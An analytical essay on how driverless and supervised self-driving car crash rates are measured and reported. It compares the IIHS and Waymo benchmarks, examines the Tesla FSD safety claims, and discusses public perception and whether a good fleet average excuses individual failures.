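Waymo employees chose the outcomes, built the benchmarks and wrote the peer-reviewed papers, so an analysis by people outside the company is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS paper behind the summary mentioned earlier, uses federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced the 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The researchers set aside 239 that were off public roads, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving, and two more with unusable descriptions.

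They put the remaining 736 through the reasonable-person test described earlier. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these 159 crashes, in just under 50 million miles.

Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is 68% fewer, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, based on 14 Waymo crashes.

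The human figure pools about 222 billion miles, 41% of them in Los Angeles, where Waymo did only 10% of its driving. This pooling makes little difference, since weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage in that city would give 192 expected crashes instead of 203, and a reduction of 67%.

The judgment about which crashes people report makes a bigger difference. If only the "yes" crashes counted, Waymo would have 25 crashes, a rate 88% below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues also checked their coding against the federal records, which showed some police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. They took this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high.

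That conclusion is doubtful because the "no" group is so large. The three percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes rather than 64, and the reduction would be 59%. But police involvement doesn't always lead to a crash report, and a car with a company's name on its side may attract more police attention than an ordinary one.

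IIHS chose the crashes and the benchmark independently, but the crash descriptions and the mileage still came from the company. Misreporting could explain the whole difference only if Waymo had overstated its miles threefold or left out about 130 reportable crashes. Companies have withheld information before. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, entered a consent order with NHTSA after failing to report fully on a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Hiding 130 crashes would be much harder, because most of them would have had another driver as a witness.

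### Why the city figures disagree

IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin. Waymo reports 90% fewer in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The last two columns of the table show the human benchmarks for injury crashes, without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes so that the two are comparable.

| | Waymo crashes and miles in IIHS study | IIHS: all reportable crashes | Waymo: injury crashes | Human injury rate per million miles, IIHS | The same, Waymo uncorrected |
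|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 in 28.2 million | 76% fewer | 71% fewer | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 25 in 16.0 million | 35% fewer | 90% fewer | 1.28 | 4.57 |
| Los Angeles | 6 in 5.2 million | 71% fewer | 65% fewer | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Austin | 2 in 0.6 million | 4% more | 84% fewer | 1.44 | 2.21 |

The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, although separate teams built them from different mileage data. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high, mainly because the two cover different areas. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars drove almost entirely within the city. Waymo used San Francisco County and gave more weight to the parts where its cars drive most.

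Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but call their choice reasonable, because people drive throughout an urban area and its boundary is easy to define. But Waymo's benchmark is better for comparing the cars with people driving on the same streets. The previous section gave a rate of 5.9 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles on San Francisco County's surface streets. Against that rate, the 1.56 that IIHS found for Waymo would be a reduction of 74% instead of 35%.

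The two percentages for San Francisco also measure different outcomes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a reduction of about 76%, based on only five Waymo crashes. The figure for all crashes is affected by California's patchy records of property damage, described earlier. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in IIHS's San Francisco data, against 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor human crashes are missing from the San Francisco data.

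Chance also matters in the smaller samples. The interval for San Francisco runs from 4% to 58% fewer crashes. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same miles, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's Austin rate is 3% higher than the human rate in the paper and 4% higher in the press release because of rounding. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with about 11 injury crashes compared with 68 expected for human drivers.

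The results for cyclists also depend on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues counted three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. Its benchmark implies 0.24 such crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 0.05, probably because a suburb has far fewer cyclists than central San Francisco.

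### Comparing crash types without miles

Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* needs no mileage data because it examines only the kinds of crashes automated cars have, not how often they crash. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, of which 456 were driverless, or 576 if cars with a remote operator are included.

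Two differences appeared under every definition that Jang tried. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, with a ratio of 0.23 to 0.46. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share, with a ratio of 0.19 to 0.56. After adjustment for intersections, lighting and speed, the odds ratios were 0.40 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.75) for turning across a path and 0.16 (0.09 to 0.31) for single-vehicle crashes.

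A smaller share doesn't by itself mean a lower rate. If a fleet had the same number of left-turn crashes but twice as many of every other type, left turns would also make up a smaller share of its total. But we can combine the shares with the IIHS rate. If driverless cars have 68% fewer crashes overall, and turning across a path accounts for 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of their crashes, the rate of such crashes is 85% to 93% lower. This estimate is rough, because the two studies screened crashes differently and Jang's includes Cruise, but it is close to the 96% reduction that Waymo reports for intersection injuries.

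The language model chose the right crash type in only 74% of the cases that Jang could check. It included too many crashes in the single-vehicle category, so correcting those errors would strengthen the result. The federal data cannot directly confirm the turning category. Jang calculates that, if the model never put other crashes in that category, it would have had to miss more than half of the real turning crashes to create the difference by mistake. Jang also ran a test that counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn. These still made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes in the unweighted data, but not after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble driverless conditions.

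An earlier study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with driving automation to 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. According to Jang's summary, the automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most matched scenarios, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

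The results on turning don't directly conflict. Abdel-Aty and Ding included supervised driver assistance, while Jang's comparison covers only driverless cars. Abdel-Aty and Ding's turning category also covers every kind of turn. Suppose that 20 of 100 human crashes involve turning, 12 of them across oncoming traffic, and that 30 of 100 crashes in an automated fleet involve turning, 4 of them across oncoming traffic. Turning would account for a larger share of the fleet's crashes, even though turning across oncoming traffic would account for a much smaller share.

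The later studies described here did not test the dawn and dusk result for driverless fleets, since Teoh and colleagues grouped dawn and dusk with daylight. They found that 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of human ones. But robotaxis probably do more of their driving at night than human drivers do, and nobody has published their mileage by lighting.

### Who hits whom

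Front-to-rear crashes account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest reduction in the table above. In most of them, another driver ran into the Waymo car. In the two-vehicle crashes Teoh and colleagues counted, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice, and other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times. Waymo's rate of hitting others was 91% lower than the human rate, with a ratio of 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37). Its rate of being hit was 40% lower, with a ratio of 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03), which is not quite statistically significant.

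Jang reaches a similar result with a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses the number of times a group's cars are hit as a substitute for their mileage. Every two-car rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that is hit, so the ratio of hitting to being hit is 1 for human drivers as a whole. For the driverless cars it was 0.121 (0.05 to 0.23), meaning they hit another car about once for every eight times they were hit.

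The method would make a car look safer than it is if the car invites rear-end crashes, for example by braking abruptly for no reason, because more hits from behind would make it look as if it had driven more miles. The rates per mile give some idea of whether this happens. In about half of the 169 expected front-to-rear injury crashes, or 85, the car would be hit from behind. If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's 88, about 78 of them were hits from behind. So other drivers seem to run into the back of Waymo's cars and cause an injury about as often as they do with human-driven cars.

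Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, so the comparison would miss one in which a Waymo car brakes and two vehicles behind it hit each other. Researchers could count these crashes involving Waymo cars from the federal reports, but there is no human figure to compare them with. To cancel out Waymo's advantage, its cars would have to have provoked 841 uncounted injury crashes of this kind, on top of the number that human drivers provoke. The comparison does count a crash in which a Waymo car stops unexpectedly and another vehicle hits it.

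Rear-end crashes also affect Waymo's most impressive percentage, a 95% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car itself. Only about 13 of the 80 airbag crashes set off an airbag in the Waymo. In a rear-end crash, the front airbags in the car behind are much more likely to deploy, so this measure favours a car that mostly gets hit from behind. The 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle is the fairer measure.

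### Insurance claims

Swiss Re's study with Waymo uses insurance claims rather than police records or federal crash reports. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the study as an unpaid partnership. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. According to Human Progress, human drivers would have had 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance, based on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

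The 88% reduction in property damage claims mentioned in the previous section has an interval of 78% to 95%, and the 92% reduction in injury claims has an interval of 72% to 99%. Both injury claims were still open when the study came out, so the final count could be lower. An earlier study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims, when about four were expected.

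In its announcement, Waymo (2024) called the result "robust evidence" that it bore no responsibility for the vast majority of its collisions. The claims support this, but they depend on how a company handles disputes as well as how its cars drive. Waymo has sensor recordings of every crash, so it can contest a doubtful claim more easily than a private driver can.

Careful human drivers may also be able to match part of Waymo's advantage over the average driver. When trained people drove Waymo's cars by hand over 14.4 million miles, they had about eight injury claims. That is 45% fewer per million miles than the human baseline (0.55 against 1.01), although the confidence intervals overlapped. The driverless cars had two claims in 25.3 million miles, a clearly lower rate, so the software seems to have done better than trained drivers too, though this comparison rests on only about ten claims.

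### Empty cars and remote staff

As the previous section explained, empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with someone aboard. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the severity gap, which concerns the share of crashes that injure someone. This doesn't mean that accounting for empty cars would erase 42% of the reduction in injury crashes.

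If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, Waymo's injury crashes in the IIHS sample would rise by about 39%, and the reduction would fall from 81% to about 74%. If we apply Jang's shares to Waymo's own figures, injury crashes rise by 56%, and the reduction falls from 82% to about 72%. Most of the reduction remains in both cases, though this adjustment is as approximate as Jang's.

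We should make this adjustment if we want to know how well the software drives, since an empty seat doesn't reflect driving skill. If we want to know how many people are hurt, an empty car is a real advantage, though extra traffic from empty trips can offset it.

The crash rates also reflect the work of remote staff who answer the software's questions. Comparisons with human drivers should include this help because it is part of the service passengers use. But the results don't show how the software would do without help, or when helpers are too busy to answer, as in the San Francisco blackout. The federal data can't separate the effects of the software from those of the staff, because they don't distinguish advising a car from steering it remotely. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice.

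### Other fleets

All the rates per mile above are Waymo's, since, as IIHS notes, no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation in the IIHS sample, 38 of them in 2023, the year it stopped driverless operation. Most were in San Francisco. To match the human crash rate there with 41 crashes, Cruise would have had to drive about 17 million driverless miles by IIHS's benchmark of 2.4 crashes per million miles, or about 7 million by the county benchmark of 5.9. The researchers judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 9 of the 41 crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. That difference could easily be due to chance.

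Amazon's Zoox had 10 reportable crashes. None is recorded as driverless, so they say little about how its cars would do alone.

Jang found that for companies other than Waymo, taken as a group, the ratio of hitting to being hit in rear-end crashes was 0.143. This is close to the overall figure, but the interval is wide, from 0 to 0.45. Several driverless systems may therefore be hit from behind more often than they hit the vehicle ahead, though the ratio doesn't show how often any of them crashes.

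These studies do not include Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, after the IIHS data and Jang's comparison period had ended. They also do not include Chinese operators' fleets in China, because NHTSA's reporting order covers only US roads.

Waymo's results can't substitute for the missing ones. Autoware.Universe is also a Level 4 system, but it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as human drivers in the simulated tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier.

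## How are failure rates reported to the public, and what misleads?

Few people read studies like those in the previous section. Most see a video of a car making an obvious mistake, a headline with a number of crashes, or a company's claim that its system is several times safer than a human driver. Readers usually can't calculate a failure rate from any of these without a number that the publisher left out.

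### Videos and raw counts

A video of a failure doesn't show how many drives went without incident, and people share it because the failure is unusual. It can still point engineers to a fault. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers, who had annotated video to train the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. One described a project on sunlight that began after a social media video showed light from a passenger's watch blinding a camera and shutting the system down.

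A raw crash count is hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Stinson (2026) warns in *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* that hundreds of accidents have happened with FSD engaged. By Tesla's count, its drivers covered about 4.4 billion miles with the system on in the US and Canada during the period its February 2026 figures cover. At the national rate of 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, human driving over that distance would result in about 14,500 crashed vehicles. Hundreds of accidents could therefore mean that the system is very safe or that most of its crashes go unreported.

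A rising crash count can also mislead, because miles driven may have risen too. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that airbag crashes rose 186% on city streets and 160% on highways in the first nine months of 2026, to 950 in all. The combined rise is about 171%, so the crash rate went up only if miles rose by less than that. The share of FSD miles driven in cities also rose, from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At Tesla's 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%.

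The same newsletter reports that Tesla's driverless robotaxis had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026. That is about 12 per million miles, with a 95% interval of 8 to 18. The rate is roughly twice Waymo's for contacts of any severity in California that summer, though the cities and the reporting rules differ.

### Percentages without counts

A percentage or ratio reported without counts doesn't show how much chance could have affected it. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Tesla's claim that FSD had 4.1 times fewer crashes than its hand-driven cars over 63 million miles in Europe. If this refers to airbag crashes, and hand-driven Teslas have them as often as in North America, about 0.5 per million miles, then hand-driven Teslas would have had about 32 over that distance and FSD about 8. A count of 8 is compatible with anything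 from a twofold to a ninefold reduction.

A report of zero collisions can be even less informative. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, reports over 793,000 test miles in eight countries with no collisions "due to" FSD's performance. A fleet that crashed as often as manually driven Teslas in North America would average about 1.6 collisions over that distance, most of them minor, and would have none 20% of the time. Trained test drivers were also supervising, and the phrase "due to" excludes collisions with other causes.

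In the same filing, FSD passed 99.2% of its intersection tests on fixed routes in six European cities, much like the car in the opening example. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in over 230,000 tests of all kinds, so a failed test was evidently much milder than a crash.

### Miles between crashes

Companies often report miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. Scanlon and colleagues advise against this in the RAVE checklist, because equal gains in miles per crash can mean unequal reductions in crashes. In their example, described earlier, an extra 250,000 miles per crash means 25% fewer crashes for one system and 50% fewer for another. The second system started with three times the crash rate, so its 50% cut prevents six times as many crashes over the same distance.

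The decision researchers Richard Larrick and Jack Soll demonstrated the same illusion with fuel economy in 2008. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 500 gallons. Going from 25 to 50 looks like a bigger change but saves only 200. Several people who wrote the checklist have seen others make this mistake with crash rates.

Tesla's quarterly figures can mislead in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports one crash per 6.69 million miles with Autopilot in the second quarter of 2025 and one per 6.36 million in the third. That drop of 330,000 miles means only 5% more crashes per mile, although it sounds large. The same drop from 963,000 miles, the figure for Teslas without Autopilot, would mean 52% more.

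"Times safer" is the same measure in another form. If average drivers have 100 crashes, a system that is twice as safe has 50. A system that is ten times as safe has only about 4 fewer crashes than one that is seven times as safe.

Some companies report only the miles driven. Tesla's filing describes 6.5 billion miles with FSD as over 6,000 human lifetimes of driving, or about 1.1 million miles per lifetime. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have about 70 deaths over 6.5 billion miles. The number of lifetimes means little without the number of deaths, which Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out is missing from Tesla's safety report.

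### Tesla's comparison with the average car

Tesla's safety report is the best-known case because it combines several of these problems, although it publishes counts. In the report, a "major collision" is a crash that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint in the Tesla. The first four columns below come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

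| | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per collision | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD engaged | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | 0.19 |
| Hand-driven Tesla with active safety features | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 0.46 |
| Hand-driven Tesla without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| US average | about 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 1.5 |

(Active safety features include automatic emergency braking. The Teslas without them are mostly early models.)

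The headline comparison is between the first and last rows, which differ eightfold. The step from hand-driven Teslas with active safety to FSD looks about twice as large as the step from the US average to those Teslas when measured in miles per collision, but only a quarter as large in collisions per mile. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety therefore already have about 80% of FSD's reduction in collisions per mile relative to the US average.

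Much of that 80% comes from how Tesla calculated the US average. It used a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed because of damage, and counted every vehicle in them. In many of these crashes, no airbag deployed. Tesla argues that this sample is the closest in severity to its own count, because most crashes in the broader police sample cause only property damage. But the towed-vehicle data also include airbag deployments, so Tesla could have used the same outcome for both rates.

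Tesla claimed at the time that drivers using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as average drivers. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters by counting airbag crashes for both groups, which reduced the ratio to about three. Benedetti said this still didn't show that FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other faults. For example, the average Tesla is about 4 years old and the average US vehicle nearly 13, and newer cars of most brands have features that prevent crashes.

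The US figure for minor collisions has a different weakness. Tesla calculated it by multiplying its US figure for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own hand-driven cars. Any error in the major figure therefore carries over to the minor one, so the claim of seven times fewer minor collisions doesn't independently support the claim about major ones.

### Tesla's comparison with its own cars

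Tesla calls the comparison with its hand-driven cars the most direct one, and it is much better because the cars come from one manufacturer and the same kind of sensor registers their crashes. But drivers use FSD more on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. The European filing's North American data from January to October 2025 are detailed enough to adjust for this.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Hand-driven | Reduction |
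|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |

Across all roads combined, FSD had 0.20 collisions per million miles and hand-driven cars had 0.51, so FSD's rate was 61% lower. If the hand-driven cars had covered FSD's mix of roads, their rate would have been about 0.39, and FSD's would have been 49% lower. After this adjustment, FSD looks about twice as safe as hand driving, not eight times as safe.

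That 49% may still be too high, because Tesla says it can't control for weather, time of day, traffic or the difficulty of the scene. Suppose half the miles on one type of road are easy and the other half are hard, with three times the crash rate. A driver who used FSD only on the easy miles would have half the average crash rate for that type of road, even if the software made no difference. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, which would skew the comparison in this way. The FSD figures also cover only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the comparison group includes older Teslas, and owners who use FSD may differ as drivers from those who don't.

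Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control seven seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as hand-driven. Koopman says a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends the data, and he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data.

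These omissions alone probably don't explain the whole difference. Tesla counted 382 major collisions with FSD in those ten months, compared with about 750 expected at the hand-driven rate, so omissions could explain the gap only if Tesla missed nearly as many collisions as it counted. It is harder to rule out that drivers used FSD on easier miles. Koopman thinks a fair comparison could even find FSD more dangerous than driving by hand.

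Tesla didn't answer Reuters' questions. On its website, it concedes that differences between its data and the government's may skew the US average in either direction, but maintains that the comparison with its own cars shows a "clear and undeniable" benefit from FSD.

In a letter of 16 June, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims, citing the mismatched crash types, the age of the cars, the five-second window and the missing data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also asked the agency to require companies to report their miles, road types, operating conditions and incidents such as blocking emergency vehicles.

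NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). The agency had earlier referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment. Tesla had meanwhile used its figures to seek approval in Europe.

### Why a supervised rate measures two things

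Even a perfect comparison would not give the failure rate of Tesla's software, because a person is supervising it. If the software makes $m$ mistakes per million miles that would each cause a crash, and the driver catches a share $c$ of them, the crash rate from those mistakes is

$$r = m(1-c)$$

A rate of 0.2 crashes per million miles under supervision could mean that a system makes 20 mistakes that would cause a crash and its driver catches 99% of them, or that it makes 2 and its driver catches 90%. The two systems would have the same record under supervision, but without a driver the first would crash ten times as often as the second.

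The rate also depends on how closely people keep watching. In the first case, a driver who relaxed and caught only 90% of the mistakes would raise the crash rate tenfold. In November 2025, Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla would look at its safety statistics and then, within a month or two, let drivers text. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed it. The statistics came from drivers whom Tesla requires to pay attention, so they can't show what would happen if drivers stopped.

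In its own filing, Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates, and objects to judging FSD by its manoeuvres alone. Counting the driver's contribution is reasonable for a product that people must supervise, but it means that nobody can use the same rate as evidence for driverless cars. Scanlon and colleagues rule out that inference for any system with a person behind the wheel.

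### The claim of 9.1 crashes against 4.1

In July 2026, a claim circulated that self-driving cars have 9.1 crashes per million miles, against 4.1 for human drivers. Both numbers match a 2015 study by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan. They had 11 crashes over about 1.2 million miles, nearly all driven by Google's test cars. (Tesla's European claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes is unrelated.)

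Schoettle and Sivak qualified their numbers more carefully than the people who repeat them. They wrote that the confidence intervals overlapped, that the self-driving cars had not been at fault in any of the crashes, and that injuries had been less severe than in crashes involving conventional cars. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) places the study among early comparisons that had fewer than 20 crashes and reached no definite conclusion.

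The comparison also mixes crashes with crashed vehicles, a mismatch described in the section on benchmarks. Human drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about 4.1 after correcting for unreported ones. Since a crash involves 1.78 vehicles on average, the matching human figure is about 7.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 9 crashes over the same miles, and the chance of 11 or more is about 27%.

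The 2015 data don't show that self-driving cars crashed more often than people. They also come from cars with test drivers aboard and software that is now more than ten years old, so they are nearly useless for judging a robotaxi in 2026.

### How people judge machine failures

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described to participants crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The public may therefore blame the driver of a supervised system even when the software made the first mistake.

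Driverless cars may be blamed for crashes they didn't cause. Julian De Freitas and colleagues' *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025) describes three experiments, with 2,677 participants, about crashes in which another driver was at fault. When the blameless vehicle was automated, participants were more likely to imagine what it could have done differently, and they held its maker more liable. This matters for Waymo because other drivers rear-end its cars far more often than its cars rear-end theirs.

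People also want more than average safety. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff et al., 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants, who were reluctant to use self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe. One reason was that people tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't impress them. The participants responded to descriptions, and passengers who have taken many uneventful rides might answer differently.

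### A model statement

Lin and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing deployed systems state what they measured, over how much driving, under what conditions and against whom. For Tesla's data, such a statement could read:

From January to October 2025, drivers supervising Full Self-Driving (FSD) in Hardware 4 Teslas in North America had 382 crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint in the Tesla. They drove 1.91 billion miles with the system on, a rate of 0.20 crashes per million miles (95% interval 0.18 to 0.22). Over the same distance and mix of road types, people manually driving Teslas with active safety features would have had about 750 such crashes, or 0.39 per million miles. The FSD count leaves out crashes more than five seconds after the driver took over, crashes that set off airbags only in another vehicle, and crashes that stopped the car from sending data. The comparison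 relies entirely on data supplied by Tesla and does not adjust for weather, time of day, traffic, the age of the car or differences between drivers.

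## Does a good average excuse a particular failure?

Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and injures a cyclist, but its fleet has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. Some people would stop the fleet, while others would keep it running because its passengers would otherwise travel in more dangerous cars.

Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week and have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. If the service stopped and people drove all those miles instead, there would be roughly 12 more injury crashes a week. The increase would probably be smaller because nobody would replace the miles driven without a passenger. In California, 52% of Waymo's miles carry a passenger. If people replaced only that share, there would be roughly 5 more injury crashes a week, or 22 a month.

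### The case for following the rate

The same reasoning applies to the decision to allow driverless cars at all. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimates US road deaths under different policies. Two of its scenarios run to 2070:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
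| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | nearly perfect |
| Safety reaches about 90% better | 2035 | at introduction |
| Cars account for 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The model assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more. But in the early scenario, the cars reach the 90% level only five years before any go on sale in the late scenario, so most of the difference probably comes from people starting to buy them 20 years sooner.

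Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, varying things like how fast people adopt the cars and how much total driving grows. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. The full report compared a threshold of 10% better than human drivers with thresholds of 75% and 90%, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. (Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the report.)

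Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry. We calculate that the risk of a backlash would have to exceed 47% for late introduction to save more lives on average. This assumes that a backlash would prevent early introduction from saving any of the 1.1 million lives, and that late introduction carries no such risk.

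A bigger problem is that nobody could tell when a fleet had passed the 10% threshold. By the formula in *Driving to Safety*, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 50 billion miles, or 240 years at Waymo's current pace. A regulator applying the threshold would have to rely on predictions.

The choice that RAND modelled is partly out of date for Waymo, which has already passed the 75% threshold with a measured 82% reduction in injury crashes, although its death rate is still uncertain. Companies also have little reason to improve further if their cars need only beat the average, as Kalra pointed out in RAND's 2016 commentary.

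### Fewer injuries in total, more for some people

A fleet can reduce total harm while increasing it for a particular group. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, 10 of them children near school buses. A driverless fleet takes over all the driving and injures 180 people a year, 30 of them children near school buses. Total injuries have fallen by 82%, but injuries to children near school buses have tripled.

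This would barely show in the overall figure. If the fleet had reduced the children's injuries as much as everyone else's, it would have injured about 152 people, a reduction of 85% instead of 82%.

Measuring the children's injury rate directly would take a long time. If human drivers injure a child near a school bus about once in 27 million miles, which is 1% of the benchmark rate for injury crashes, a study needs about 80 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet's rate is three times as high. A fleet with that rate would by then have injured about nine children, compared with three for human drivers. Illegal passes of stopped buses are far more common than injuries, so counting them would reveal the problem much sooner.

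In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines an extreme case in which driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, killed by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject this outcome, and thinks they would be right to. In a less extreme case, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple from 7,522 a year, and total deaths still fall by about 44%.

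Waymo's record shows no such shift among broad groups, since its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are also far below the human benchmark. But children near school buses are too small a part of the pedestrian total for it to show that they are safer too.

Harm can also concentrate in particular places. In a slide presentation, Koopman (2024) noted that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department were in the Tenderloin, a poor district in the city centre. Whether 11 is too many depends on how much the cars drove there. If 5% of their driving was in the Tenderloin, 11 or more incidents would occur there by chance about once in 1,000 times. If 15% was, we would expect about 11.

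However, as with suspected causes of a failure, someone who checks enough groups of people will probably find one that seems worse off purely by chance. A claim that a fleet has moved risk onto a group is much stronger if someone named the group in advance or can point to a mechanism.

### "They would have died anyway"

In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes two opposing comparisons with medical trials. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times argued that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that driverless cars have reached that point. A writer with a forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence*, replied that a drug company can't escape its duties after a death in a trial by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier found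 both arguments compelling.

The reply is right about duties, but it doesn't show that deaths should stop a trial. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die on the old treatment and 60 of 1,000 die on the new one, 3 of them because of a contaminated batch. The trial should continue because the new treatment is clearly better, but the company must still withdraw the batch and answer to the families of those three patients.

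The excuse that the victims "would have died anyway" is also weaker for a driverless car than for a cancer drug. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city of a million, and a driverless fleet would kill 50. The average resident's chance of being killed by a human driver that year is 1 in 10,000, so almost all of the 50 people killed by the fleet would have survived the year with human drivers. The fleet would therefore prevent about 100 deaths and cause about 50 others. The main exception is a crash that somebody else starts, such as a drunk driver hitting whatever car is at the intersection. A cancer patient who dies in a trial, by contrast, may well have died without the drug. Cancer patients also agree to join a trial, while pedestrians have no say in which cars they meet.

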